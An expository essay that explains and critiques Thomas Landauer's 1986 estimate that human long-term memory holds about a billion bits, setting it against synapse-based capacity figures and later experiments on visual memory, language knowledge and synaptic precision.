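# Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate that people remember about a billion bits

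## What Landauer wanted to measure

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas K. Landauer estimated that an adult holds about a billion bits (125 megabytes) of learned information in long-term memory. As plain text, at one byte per character, that would fill about 250 books of half a million characters each. His paper, *How Much Do People Remember?*, appeared in *Cognitive Science* and draws on experiments in which people read, looked at or listened to something and later took a test on it.

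Landauer wanted to know little more than the order of magnitude of human memory, whether it holds millions of bits, billions, or millions of billions. A million bits is a short pamphlet's worth of text, while a million billion is 125 terabytes, a million times Landauer's answer. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1988), quotes the questions for which Landauer thought this rough precision was enough. They include how much storage a computer would need to mimic human performance, or, as Landauer put it, "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?" They also include whether the physical unit of memory is likely to be a part of a molecule, a synapse (the junction through which one nerve cell acts on another), a whole cell or a circuit of cells.

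Even a rough number could bear on the brain question. The auditory scientist Alain de Cheveigné (2025), in *Graceful forgetting*, puts the brain at roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. If people remember 10⁹ bits, there are a hundred neurons and a hundred thousand synapses for every bit, and a theorist can spread each remembered fact over a whole circuit. If they remember 10¹⁵ bits, every synapse has to hold ten of them, and the theorist has to look inside the synapse. An error of a factor of two or three in the estimate would not change these conclusions, but an error of a factor of a million would.

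Landauer (1932–2014) took his doctorate at Harvard in 1960 and spent 25 years at Bell Labs and its successor companies, where he managed a group that studied information science and how people use computers. When he made the estimate, he worked for one of those successors, Bell Communications Research. He later became better known for latent semantic analysis, a method that infers how close words are in meaning from the texts they appear in, and in 1998 he became founding president of a company that used it to score essays automatically.

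Landauer's employer was connected to Bell Labs, where Claude Shannon had begun modern information theory to analyse how much information a telephone line can carry. Merkle describes Landauer as treating memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, whose capacity can be worked out by measuring what goes in and what comes out.

De Cheveigné similarly pictures memory as a message to one's future self, but thinks the comparison with a telephone message is strained. A telephone message is encoded once, whereas a brain with limited room has to keep rewriting its message to fit new material in, like a diarist whose whole diary may never exceed a thousand words. This seems right, but it is a limited problem for a single experiment, because the final test measures what survived, regardless of any rewriting along the way. It is a bigger problem for extrapolating from one experiment to a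 lifetime, since what a person learned on Monday may have to shrink to make room for what they learn on Friday.

### Counting bits in a memory test

A bit is the information someone gains by ruling out one of two equally likely possibilities. Picking one of four equally likely possibilities takes two bits and picking one of eight takes three, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities.

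Possibilities are seldom equally likely, though, so merely counting them gives far too large an answer. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a paper on how slowly people take in and act on information, illustrates the mistake with a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. If the keyboard had 32 keys, all equally likely, each keystroke would carry five bits and the typist would produce fifty bits a second. But English text is very predictable. After "the typist copied the manuscr", the next letter is almost certain. The paper's subtitle puts the pace of human life at 10 bits a second, which for this typist would be about one bit per keystroke.

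The same care applies to memory. Take a passage with one word blanked out. People who have never read the passage supply the missing word a quarter of the time, just from the surrounding sentence. People who have read it supply the word half the time. The information that reading gave them about that word is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

A person with a one-in-four chance of guessing the word is two bits short of knowing it. Reading raised the chance to one in two, which left the person one bit short, a gain of one bit.

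What counts is the ratio and not the difference. Going from a half to certainty is also one bit, and so is going from one chance in a hundred to two, even though that last reader still gets the word wrong 98 times out of 100. Going from 90 per cent to certainty is worth only 0.15 bits, because there was so little left to learn. To get a total for the passage one adds up the gains word by word, taking care not to count the same piece of knowledge twice. (A reader who remembers that the story is set on a ship will do better on "anchor", "deck" and "captain" all at once.)

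Averaging scores across a group can inflate the estimate. Suppose half of the readers know the word for certain and the other half have forgotten it and guess correctly one time in four. The group scores 62.5 per cent, and the formula applied to that average gives 1.32 bits. The true average is one bit, because each person who knows the word has two bits and each person who doesn't has none. An error of about a third, as in this case, is too small to matter when the choice is between millions and billions of bits.

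This calculation needs a good estimate of the chance of getting the word right without reading the passage, and that estimate has to come from testing people. Without a control group, an experimenter might assume that a blind guess among, say, 50,000 English words has one chance in 50,000 of being right. A reader who then gets the word half the time would appear to have remembered 14.6 bits. Measured against the control group's score of one in four, the same reader has remembered one bit. The other 13.6 bits come from knowledge of English and of what people tend to write about, which the reader acquired years earlier. That knowledge is also in long-term memory and belongs in any lifetime total, but it shouldn't be counted as learned from the passage. As Merkle notes, many of the experiments Landauer analysed compared a group that had seen the material with one that had not.

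Multiple-choice tests still require a comparison with people who never saw the passage. A blind guess among four options succeeds one time in four, but if two of the options are silly, an intelligent person who never saw the passage will score one half. A reader who also scores one half has learned nothing, but an experimenter who assumed one-in-four odds would credit that reader with one bit.

The form of the test also affects how much memory it detects. In free recall, people report whatever they remember, so a person with only a faint memory of the material will report nothing and score nothing. True/false and multiple-choice questions are more sensitive because a faint memory is often enough to lead someone to the right answer. A person who could not recall the word "anchor" unaided may still pick it from a list of four more often than they would by chance, and the formula converts that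 above-chance accuracy into bits. Merkle gives this sensitivity as one of the strengths of the data.

Recognition tests detect weak memories well but are poor at measuring how much detail strong ones contain. A question with four equally tempting options can reveal at most two bits, so someone who knows the whole passage by heart scores the same two bits on it as someone who barely knows the answer.

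### What people remember and what the brain could hold

Landauer measured what he called functional information content, the amount of learned information that a person's performance shows to be in memory, however the brain stores it. This differs from hardware capacity, which is the amount of information the brain's physical parts could hold.

A 200-page notebook with 2,000 characters a page and eight bits a character has room for about 3.2 million bits. Suppose its owner has used it only to write down a ten-digit phone number, in large numerals and several times over in case a page gets torn out. The phone number is about 33 bits. Counting the pages would give the first figure, while asking the owner for the number would give the second. Both are correct, and they differ by a factor of roughly a hundred thousand, which happens to be about the gap between Landauer's 10⁹ bits and a count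 of 10¹⁴ synapses at one bit each.

People cannot remember more than their brains can hold, so a sound measurement of how much they remember gives a lower bound on the brain's storage capacity. It doesn't give an upper bound, because some of that capacity may be unused or may store things the measurement doesn't cover.

A test also doesn't reach everything physically stored in the brain. De Cheveigné points out that forgetting may be a loss of conscious access to memories rather than of the traces themselves, and cites experiments that show massive implicit memory for sensory patterns. By this account, memory researchers are clearly divided over whether the brain might keep every bit of its sensory input. Landauer's number cannot settle that dispute, because a trace that no test can reach takes up room in the brain but adds nothing to functional information content. For the same reason, a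 better test could raise the number without any change in anyone's brain.

Landauer himself insisted on the distinction between how much people remember and how much they could remember. He titled his 1988 reply to criticism of the estimate *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Merkle, writing the same year, praises the 1986 paper for measuring the "actual functional capacity" of human memory, a phrase that conflates the two. The experiments can show how much people remember. Inferring capacity from that would require some reason to think that memory is full, or that people were already taking in as much as they could, and a test score alone doesn't provide one.

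### Estimates made before 1986

People had been estimating the size of human memory for about three centuries, and de Cheveigné calls their results "very disparate". Merkle sees a trend from extravagant early figures down to Landauer's more modest and better supported one. His reading is less convincing because the estimates were not all of the same thing.

The natural philosopher Robert Hooke gave a lecture on memory to the Royal Society in London on 21 June 1682. He treated memory as a physical organ, a "repository", and set out to calculate how many ideas it takes in over a day and over a lifetime. The members asked him to read the lecture again the following week for those who had missed it. Some of them then objected that it tended to make the soul mechanical, which Hooke denied.

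By an idea, Hooke meant more than a sensation. In *The Posthumous Works of Robert Hooke*, printed in 1705, he holds that nothing can be stored without the directing power of the soul, and that impressions fade if the soul does not act on them. In modern terms, he was counting only what a person attends to. The totals cited today are about two billion ideas for Hooke himself, or one every second for 63 years, and a hundred million for an average person.

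Modern writers sometimes quote these totals in bits, but Hooke cannot have meant bits, since Shannon's theory came more than two and a half centuries later. Any conversion is a guess. At ten bits an idea, the average person's hundred million ideas would come to exactly Landauer's billion bits, and at a thousand bits an idea, to a hundred billion. Still, Hooke's procedure is closer to Landauer's than anything that came between them in this short history. Both men asked how fast material enters memory and multiplied by the length of a life, but Landauer could take the rate from experiments.

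The highest figure, 10²⁰ bits, comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's book *The Computer and the Brain*. According to Merkle, it is an estimate of all the nerve impulses the brain conducts in a lifetime. As a count of impulses it is plausible, since it amounts to about one impulse every two seconds in each of 10¹¹ neurons over 70 years. But it would equal the size of memory only if every impulse stored a separate bit and the brain never lost any of them. Merkle thinks the figure is almost certainly too high, which seems right, since each of de Cheveigné's 10¹⁴ synapses would have to hold a million bits.

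Most of the other hardware estimates start from the number of synapses. The counts Merkle had seen ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, which at one bit per synapse gives the same number of bits of memory. Estimators commonly presumed that each synapse holds a few bits, which would raise the totals by the same factor. Synapses are at least a plausible place to store memories, but the counts disagree by a factor of a hundred, and in the 1980s the number of bits per synapse was a presumption (later work has tried to measure it). The brain is also highly redundant, so a great many synapses may store the same thing or nothing, and many must also be used for seeing, moving and breathing.

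Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits is ten thousand times smaller than the lowest of these synapse figures and a million times smaller than the highest. He used experiments on what people could still recognise or supply after a delay to estimate how many bits they had taken in per second of study. This method required no assumptions about synapses.

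## How the billion-bit figure was calculated

Landauer used several methods to arrive at a billion bits. He measured how fast information enters long-term memory and multiplied that rate by the length of a life. He then repeated the calculation with an allowance for forgetting. He also worked backwards from what adults demonstrably know. The input rate matters most because the first two methods both depend on it. It is the number of bits per second that enter long-term memory while a person studies or attends to something.

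### From test scores to bits per second

To estimate the input rate, Landauer reanalysed his own experiments and those of other psychologists. According to Merkle, people memorised texts, pictures, spoken words and sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, and were tested minutes to days later. Landauer calculated how many bits they had remembered and divided that by the time they were given to memorise the material. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

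A reading experiment with invented scores shows how the conversion works. Suppose people read a 600-word passage in two minutes, an ordinary pace. Later the experimenter shows them the passage with some of the words blanked out, and they fill in 33 per cent of the blanks correctly. People who never read it manage 25 per cent. The gain per word is

log₂(0.33 / 0.25) = 0.4 bits

If the blanks are a fair sample of the passage, the readers remembered 600 × 0.4 = 240 bits of it. They spent 120 seconds reading, so their input rate was two bits per second.

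People who had read the passage did only eight points better than people who had never seen it, so they remembered little of it. At one bit per character, five characters per word and five words per second, a reader sees about 25 bits per second. A reader who retains two of those bits keeps 8 per cent of the information.

The rate is also sensitive to small differences in the scores. If the readers had filled in 29 per cent of the blanks, their rate would be about one bit per second, and at 38 per cent it would be about three. This hardly matters for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it makes the difference between one bit per second and two fairly unimportant.

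This kind of test probably underestimates how much readers remember. Someone who remembers only that the passage was about a bank robbery gets no credit for it, because anyone can infer that from the words still on the page.

Nonsense syllables are simpler, and psychologists like them because people know almost nothing about them beforehand. With 20 consonants and 5 vowels, an experimenter can make 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 syllables like "dax", so a syllable chosen at random carries about 11 bits. A person who learned one every five and a half seconds would take in two bits per second. A blind guess is almost never right, so the experimenter hardly needs a control group.

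### Pictures and the random code

Nobody can list all the pictures an experimenter might have shown, so Landauer needed another way to turn recognition scores into bits. The cognitive scientists Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain that he imagined memory storing each picture as a random code. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, which applies the same model to four- and six-year-olds, describes it in more detail. Each picture gets a string of b bits. At the test, a person sees an old picture and a new one and has to say which is old. Mistakes happen when two pictures have the same string. Longer strings make these collisions rarer, so the string length can be estimated from the percentage of correct answers.

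One simple way to write this down is to suppose that a person who has studied N pictures has to guess whenever the new picture's string matches any of the old ones. Half of those guesses will be wrong:

error rate = ½ × (1 − e^(−N/2^b))

In an experiment the psychologist Roger Shepard ran in the 1960s, people looked at 612 pictures for about six seconds each and, tested straight afterwards, picked the right picture from a pair 98 per cent of the time. An error rate of 2 per cent means collisions in 4 per cent of the pairs. With 612 pictures, that rate requires about 15,000 possible strings, which makes b about 13.9 bits. Dividing by six seconds gives 2.3 bits per second, close to the general rate.

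But Shepard chose the six-second viewing time, and other experimenters found that they could cut it to one second a picture without hurting recognition much. If the code is about as long after one second as after six, the input rate is roughly 14 bits per second. Experimenters tend to choose a pace at which people can do the task, but not perfectly. If the rate depends partly on that pace, it is less remarkable than Merkle thinks that the rate was the same for every kind of material.

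A choice between two pictures can reveal at most one bit, and when people choose correctly 98 per cent of the time, scoring the choice directly gives about 0.86 bits. The other 13 of the 14 bits are inferred from the model, based on how detailed a record must be to keep a new picture from being confused with any of the 612 old ones.

The length of the code therefore depends on the size of the collection as well as on the picture. Each time the number of pictures doubles, the code needs one more bit to keep the same accuracy.

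This limits how much later experiments can confirm. Landauer's own range was 10 to 14 bits per item. Using his model, Brady and colleagues got 13.8 bits for adults who scored 93 per cent, and the study of four- and six-year-olds got 10.43. Mollica and Piantadosi find it striking that both results fall within his range, but the model gives roughly 10 to 14.5 bits for most experiments with hundreds or thousands of pictures and good scores. By the formula above, 300 pictures at 90 per cent correct give a little over 10 bits, and 10,000 pictures at 83 per cent (a result from the 1970s) give about 14.5.

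The children's study used a much smaller set of pictures than the adults' study. A set one tenth the size by itself shortens the code by 3.3 bits, which is about the whole difference between the two results, so they also don't show that children store less about each picture than adults do.

### A lifetime at two bits per second

The simplest lifetime total assumes that nothing that enters long-term memory is ever forgotten. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years has 1.47 billion waking seconds. At two bits per second, that is 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes. Merkle reports Landauer's total as somewhat over a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes, which is as close a match as such rough figures allow.

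The table shows how the total changes with the input rate and the hours a day that rate applies. The bottom row uses the rate from the one-second pictures.

| Input rate | 4 hours a day | 16 hours a day | 24 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 0.4 billion bits | 1.5 billion bits | 2.2 billion bits |
| 2 bits per second | 0.7 billion bits | 2.9 billion bits | 4.4 billion bits |
| 14 bits per second | 5 billion bits | 21 billion bits | 31 billion bits |

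The largest of these totals is about 80 times the smallest, so "a billion" is a rough figure. But even the largest is hundreds of times smaller than 10¹³ bits, the lowest of the synapse-based figures. To reach 10¹³ bits, a person would have to store 6,800 bits every waking second for 70 years.

Sixteen hours a day is probably too high. People in memory experiments are concentrating on material that is new to them, which they don't do for much of their waking life. Someone who has made coffee in the same kitchen for ten years learns very little from doing it again. If only four hours a day resemble the experiments, the total falls below a billion.

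Landauer's estimate also leaves out some learning, which would make it too low. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle. A person may also learn a movement, a tune and a face at the same time, and an experiment that tests only one of them will miss the rest. It's hard to say whether the idle hours or the untested learning has the larger effect. But to raise the total a thousandfold, the untested learning would have to add about 2,000 bits per second, day after day.

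### Subtracting what people forget

The tests came minutes to days after study, so the input rate already leaves out whatever people forget almost at once. To account for what they forget over the following months and years, Landauer also needed a loss rate, the share of stored information that people forget per unit of time.

A standard equation shows what forgetting does to the total. It serves here as an illustration and is not taken from Landauer's paper. Suppose a person takes in r bits a year and loses a fixed share k of everything in memory each year. After T years the amount left is

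M = (r/k) × (1 − e^(−kT))

A person who stores two bits per second for 16 hours a day adds 42 million bits a year. If the person loses 1.25 per cent a year, 1.2 billion bits remain at age 35 and 2.0 billion at age 70. The second figure is two thirds of the total without loss, so forgetting at this rate does not change the order of magnitude.

With faster forgetting, the store soon reaches a ceiling of r/k bits, where the person loses as much each year as they take in. For a loss of 1.25 per cent a year the ceiling is 3.4 billion bits, which nobody lives long enough to reach. At 5 per cent a year it is about 0.8 billion, and a 70-year-old has nearly reached it. At 1 per cent a *day* it is only 12 million, and the person reaches it within a couple of years.

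So the answer depends heavily on how people forget over decades, and short experiments are a poor guide to that. If one person loses half of any new material in the first year and keeps the rest for good, while another loses half of what is left every year, a test after one year would find no difference between them. After 70 years, the first would have about 1.5 billion bits and the second about 60 million.

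Real forgetting seems to be closer to the first pattern, at least for things people have learned properly. When psychologists tested former students on a psychology course they had taken years before, the students' memory for research methods and general facts was above chance, and those who had finished longer ago did no worse. Names faded faster than concepts. These results support the billion-bit figure only in part, because students study their course material for months and revise it for exams, whereas people in many of the laboratory experiments saw each item once and may not remember it for nearly as long.

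Researchers also disagree somewhat about the shape of the forgetting curve. In many accounts, forgetting slows as memories age. Some data fit a straight line better, which means people lose the same amount in each period and so a growing share of what remains. If that pattern continued for decades, all old memories would eventually be lost.

### Working back from what people know

Landauer could avoid input rates by asking how much information adults must have in memory to perform as they do. One of his examples was vocabulary. According to Mollica and Piantadosi, he used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed about 30 to 50 bits to store the sound of each word.

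Mollica and Piantadosi take 40,000 words and idioms as a typical vocabulary. By Landauer's estimate of the bits needed per word, storing them would take between 1.2 and 2 million bits, at most 0.2 per cent of a billion. Even 80,000 words, the top of the range they quote, would need at most 4 million bits.

Vocabulary alone falls far short of the total. At 30 to 50 bits per item, a billion bits is 20 to 33 million items, or roughly one new item learned and kept for every waking minute of a lifetime. That isn't absurd, given how many faces, streets, tunes, plots and pieces of gossip people know. But any total for everything people know has to rest on a guess about how much they know besides words.

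Landauer's figure of 30 to 50 bits per word is also open to question. Mollica and Piantadosi used simple statistical models to calculate how surprising the sequence of sounds in an English word is. The average was 43 bits per word when the calculation left out the order of the sounds. It fell to 33 bits when each sound was predicted from the one before it, 24 bits from the previous two, and 16 bits from the previous three. Their best guess for the true figure is 10 bits. Knowing which sounds tend to follow which in English leaves less to memorise for each new word, so Landauer's range seems to fit someone who hardly knows these patterns.

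The meanings of words take more information to store than their sounds. Mollica and Piantadosi treat the meaning of a word as a small region in a space with a few hundred dimensions. Before learning the word, a person has no idea where in the space its meaning lies, and learning it narrows the location to that region. Using distances between words in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that this takes between half a bit and two bits per dimension. At one bit for each of 300 dimensions, a word's meaning takes 300 bits, and 40,000 meanings take 12 million.

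The lower estimate assumes that people are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. That still takes about 550,000 bits. The upper estimate is 40 million bits. The range is wide because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of, and the "space" is only a convenient way to get a number.

Adding grammar, speech sounds and word frequencies hardly changes their best guess, which is 12.5 million bits for everything an adult has learned about how English works. Over 18 years, this is about 1,900 bits a day. Two bits per second for 16 hours would add up to 115,000 bits a day, sixty times as much. The two figures are compatible because knowing English is different from knowing what one has read and heard in English. But if Landauer is right, nearly everything people remember is something other than the language itself.

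### How far the methods check one another

Mollica and Piantadosi report that all of Landauer's estimates converged on the same order of magnitude. Much of that agreement would occur even if the figure were wrong, because the lifetime total and the total after forgetting use the same kind of input rate. If that rate is ten times too high, both totals are ten times too high and still agree. Their agreement does show that forgetting is slow enough to have little effect on the total, provided that the loss rate is right.

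Working back from what people know is a more independent method. It doesn't depend on how quickly anyone learned a word or how much they forgot along the way, so it could in principle have contradicted the other two. Its weak point is the step from words to everything else. A guess that people know 20 million things gives about a billion bits, but a guess of two million gives a hundred million bits and a guess of 200 million gives ten billion, and it would be hard to prove either guess wrong. There is no reason to think that Landauer picked his assumptions to make the answers match, but because this estimate depends so heavily on a guess, its agreement with an earlier one is only modest evidence.

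A better argument for the figure is that the input rate comes from a variety of experiments. Merkle considers the result fairly robust because it draws on many experimenters and doesn't depend on the details of any one study. He is right that pooling experiments averages out their individual quirks, but it can't correct for a habit the experimenters share, such as letting people look at each picture for several seconds when one would do. That alone could make the rate for pictures about six times too low.

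## Objections and later measurements

Hunter (1988) challenged the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, published in the journal where the estimate had appeared, and Landauer replied in the same issue. Lawrence Hunter was then in Yale's computer science department, according to the address on his other commentary that year, *Some memory, but no mind*. Mollica and Piantadosi call his article a detailed critique but do not describe its arguments or Landauer's answers. The title of the reply distinguishes what people remember from what they could remember, but it doesn't show how Landauer answered any particular objection.

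Whatever Hunter argued, the method has some obvious weak points, and later experiments help to show how much they matter.

### Memories the tests miss

A test detects only the memories it covers. Suppose someone sees a picture of a teacup and later has to say whether they saw a teacup or a tractor. They may also remember the colour of the cup and the chip in its rim, but the test doesn't measure their memory of either.

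In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) tested memory for such details. They showed 14 adults 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each and told them to try to remember everything about each one. Each person then saw 300 pairs of pictures and said which one in each pair was old. The participants did not know beforehand which pictures would be tested or what the alternatives would be. They were right 92.5 per cent of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind, such as a second teacup, and 87.2 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

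Under Landauer's random-code model, the results for pairs with different kinds of object imply 13.8 bits per picture. For the harder pairs, Brady and colleagues assumed that the code has extra bits for details within a category. If a person remembers two bits about which teacup they saw, one new teacup in four will match those bits by chance. The person then has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the error rate is 12.5 per cent, very close to the measured rate. Two more bits for the object's state bring the total to 17.8 bits per picture.

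Brady and colleagues describe their findings as raising the lower bound on memory capacity by an order of magnitude, from about 14,000 possible codes to 228,000. The information per picture rises by only 29 per cent, and by less if some of the same details help with both kinds of hard pair.

Asking more questions would raise the figure further, but Brady and colleagues warn that the answers would overlap. For example, someone who remembers an object's state probably also knows something about its orientation. Multiplying the total by a thousand with questions worth two bits each would require about 9,000 independent questions about every picture. It is hard to think of that many independent facts about an object such as a teacup, and harder to believe that people learn them in three seconds.

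Storing 17.8 bits in three seconds is a rate of about six bits per second, three times Landauer's. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that would come to 8.7 billion bits if people forgot nothing. But the experiment measured retention only over hours. While viewing the pictures, people also had to press a key whenever one repeated. They caught nearly all the repeats after gaps of up to 63 pictures, but only about 80 per cent after a gap of 1,023, or about two hours. The results support a rate of a few bits per second, but they support a lifetime total in the billions only if people keep most of those bits for decades.

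Two picture experiments also raise a problem for the random-code model. Landauer found that people retained about 10 bits per picture in both, one with 20 pictures and the other with 400, which suggested a standard amount per picture. But under the model, people with 13.8-bit codes should have scored 98.6 per cent on the 400 pictures, and they scored 86 per cent. Both results can be right, because the pictures and conditions differed, but then there is no standard number of bits per picture.

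Some memories are difficult to recall consciously, which makes them hard to find by asking directly. In *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment*, people saw a set of unfamiliar objects and took an indirect test about three weeks later. They were more likely to call an object old if it had been in the earlier set. Since the earlier experience changed their answers, it counts towards functional information content. But a slight change in how often someone gives an answer amounts to only a fraction of a bit, so a great many such memories would be needed to change the order of magnitude of Landauer's estimate.

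The neuroscientist Yadin Dudai reviewed estimates of memory size in *How Big Is Human Memory, or On Being Just Useful Enough* (1997). He asks how researchers can be sure that they have measured memory capacity and not "merely the occasional ability to tap it". This matters less for Landauer's estimate, because he was trying to measure what people can use. Dudai also asks what counts as an item in long-term memory. Counting bits partly avoids that question, because researchers can count the possibilities a wedding guest can rule out without deciding whether the wedding is one memory or a hundred. The difficulty returns when two questions about the wedding draw on the same memory. Dudai calls the capacity of human memory "still an enigma", which is fair for capacity but a little too pessimistic about the amount people can be shown to remember.

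### Skills and everyday life

Merkle's example of riding a bicycle is harder to answer. A cyclist has clearly learned something, but tests with pictures or missing words can't detect it.

One possible limit comes from the paper on human slowness that supplied the earlier example of the typist. It draws on studies from most of a century that put human throughput, the rate at which people take in and act on information, at about 10 bits per second, with about the same rate for perception and movement. If people stored all 10 bits during every waking second, they would accumulate 15 billion bits in 70 years.

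The throughput of 10 bits per second isn't a firm limit on how much people remember when they learn skills. It measures how fast people can choose among actions, but someone learning to ride a bicycle also adjusts to signals from the eyes, muscles and inner ear. Those signals carry far more than 10 bits per second, and it's unclear how much of that information people retain. Part of the ability to balance is also innate, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of learned information. It would be surprising if motor skills added hundreds of billions of bits, but the memory experiments can't rule it out.

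For things people consciously study, the throughput figure is more helpful. Landauer's two bits per second would mean that people keep about a fifth of what they process, which is plausible. The throughput studies don't measure retention, so they can't confirm the fifth. They do make a total far above 15 billion bits difficult to reach through attentive study. (The 14 bits per second inferred from one-second pictures is slightly over the limit, but both numbers are too rough for that to matter.)

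Brady and colleagues' experiment also differed from everyday life. They asked people to memorise objects from mostly distinct categories, and they acknowledge that people often fail to take in such details when they aren't trying to memorise them. In some experiments, people didn't notice that the person they were talking to had been replaced by someone else. However, Kuhbandner (2020), in *Real-World Objects Are Represented in Visual Long-Term Memory*, cites evidence that people store objects very precisely even when they pay them no attention and don't intend to learn them.

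The average rate at which people store information in waking life is uncertain, but it seems unlikely to be a hundred times lower than the laboratory rate. A rate that low would reduce the total of 2.9 billion bits, which assumes no forgetting, to 29 million. This is less than two and a half times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for knowledge of English, and it would also have to include every face, place, story and event a person remembers.

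### Knowledge needed to understand a memory

People encode new memories with the help of old ones. Someone who hears that the new neighbour looks like a thin Winston Churchill can remember it in a few bits, but only because they already know what Churchill looked like. Those bits would be useless if copied into another person's head without that earlier memory.

The random-code model ignores the content of what people remember. Brady and colleagues describe its bits as content-independent addresses, and the model gives the same code length for 80 per cent correct on 100 natural scenes as for 80 per cent correct on 100 coloured letters. A computer could match their participants by storing an 18-bit label for each image file, which would take under six kilobytes for all 2,500. This would work only because the computer would receive exactly the same file both times. A person never gets exactly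 the same image on the retina twice and must first recognise a door as a door. People in the experiment could also describe details that had helped them choose, which they could not do from the labels alone.

The best defense of Landauer's estimate is that this background knowledge only has to be counted once. Whatever people learned earlier in life should already be included in a sum over the whole lifetime, and whatever they were born with isn't learned information. This argument works for Churchill's face but is less convincing for learning to see, which infants do mostly before anyone can give them a memory test, and perhaps at a very different rate.

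Researchers have also tried to estimate how much background knowledge language requires. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated 12.5 million bits, the 1.5 megabytes in their paper's title, which would be just over 1 per cent of a billion. They calculated that grammar accounts for only 697 of those bits, the amount needed to pick out the right structures for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English.

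To estimate how much people know about word frequency, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and 76.6 per cent of the answers were right. They infer that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word, or 80,000 bits for the whole vocabulary. Their calculation counts every pair from the same level as an error. If people guess in those cases and are right half the time, two levels are enough to explain the score and the figure halves, though this makes no real difference to the total.

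Mollica and Piantadosi say that their result is of the same order as Landauer's estimate for language. Their result covers only one domain, so it doesn't independently support a total of a billion bits. It also isn't entirely independent of Landauer, because the 300 dimensions they use for meaning come from his later work with Susan Dumais. They leave out people's knowledge of which words tend to follow which. People use that knowledge to fill in a blank in a passage they have never read, so the background needed for reading must be larger than 12.5 million bits. Even ten times that amount would fit well within Landauer's total.

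*Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* gives a rougher estimate of everything a person knows. It assumes that the everyday knowledge a person has that isn't in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is about equal in size to the part of the encyclopaedia the person doesn't know. A person's knowledge would then be about as large as the encyclopaedia, which fits on two CDs when compressed, or roughly 10 billion bits. This is ten times Landauer's figure, which is fairly good agreement, but both quantities assumed to be equal are guesses.

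### How many bits a synapse can store

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used the sizes of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories, to estimate how many bits a synapse can store. Larger synapses are generally stronger. When one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of another cell, both have received the same signals. If experience sets their strength, they should be equally strong, so any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is.

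In 17 such pairs from three rats, the sizes typically varied by only about 8 per cent, while the largest synapses in the tissue were 60 times the size of the smallest. About 26 sizes fit in that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time. Since log₂ 26 is 4.7, each synapse could store 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

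News reports turned this into a figure for the whole brain. PsyPost's *memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* quotes Terrence Sejnowski, one of the senior researchers, as estimating "at least a petabyte", or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte would require 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, more than the highest count Merkle had seen in 1988. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the total is 59 terabytes, a seventeenth of a petabyte. Both figures assume that synapses throughout the human brain are like those in a tiny part of the rat's.

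A later analysis, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, reports that in several mammalian brains each dendritic spine, the small knob on which such a synapse sits, holds between 1.9 and 3.4 bits. For rat hippocampus it gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits and attributes the difference from Bartol's figure to the method of calculation. It also estimates that the spines in a cubic centimetre of cortex can hold 1 to 1.5 trillion bits. At that density, Landauer's billion bits would fit into a cubic millimetre.

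Other evidence points to fewer bits per synapse. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites a few experiments in which synapses switched between just two strengths, which would be one bit each. But synapses may also store information in ways other than their strength. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* also counts the choice of where a new synapse grows. If it could grow in any of 1,000 places, its location could carry up to 10 more bits.

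The table divides hardware capacity by Landauer's 10⁹ bits, counting only the strengths of synapses.

| Bits per synapse | 10¹³ synapses | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 2.7 | 27,000 | 270,000 | 2.7 million |
| 4.7 | 47,000 | 470,000 | 4.7 million |

The uncertainty about how many synapses there are matters much more here than the dispute over bits per synapse.

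### What the extra capacity might do

Landauer speculated that the large ratio lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. A smell, a name or half a tune can bring back the same memory, and people can use it to answer questions they hadn't anticipated when they stored it. A store that packed each fact into the fewest possible bits would probably be much harder to search in so many ways.

The idea fits Landauer's earlier work, in which he tried to explain human memory with random storage and undirected search (Landauer, 1975). In such a store, finding a memory with only one copy could take a long time, but a search starting anywhere would soon reach one of a thousand scattered copies.

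Models of neural networks give the speculation some support. According to *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, the settings that let a network retrieve the most patterns don't always make the best use of its synapses, at least when each pattern involves few active neurons. Good retrieval can therefore leave storage capacity unused. But this is far from explaining a factor of a million. Even storing every fact separately under a thousand different cues, which seems generous, would account for only a factor of a thousand.

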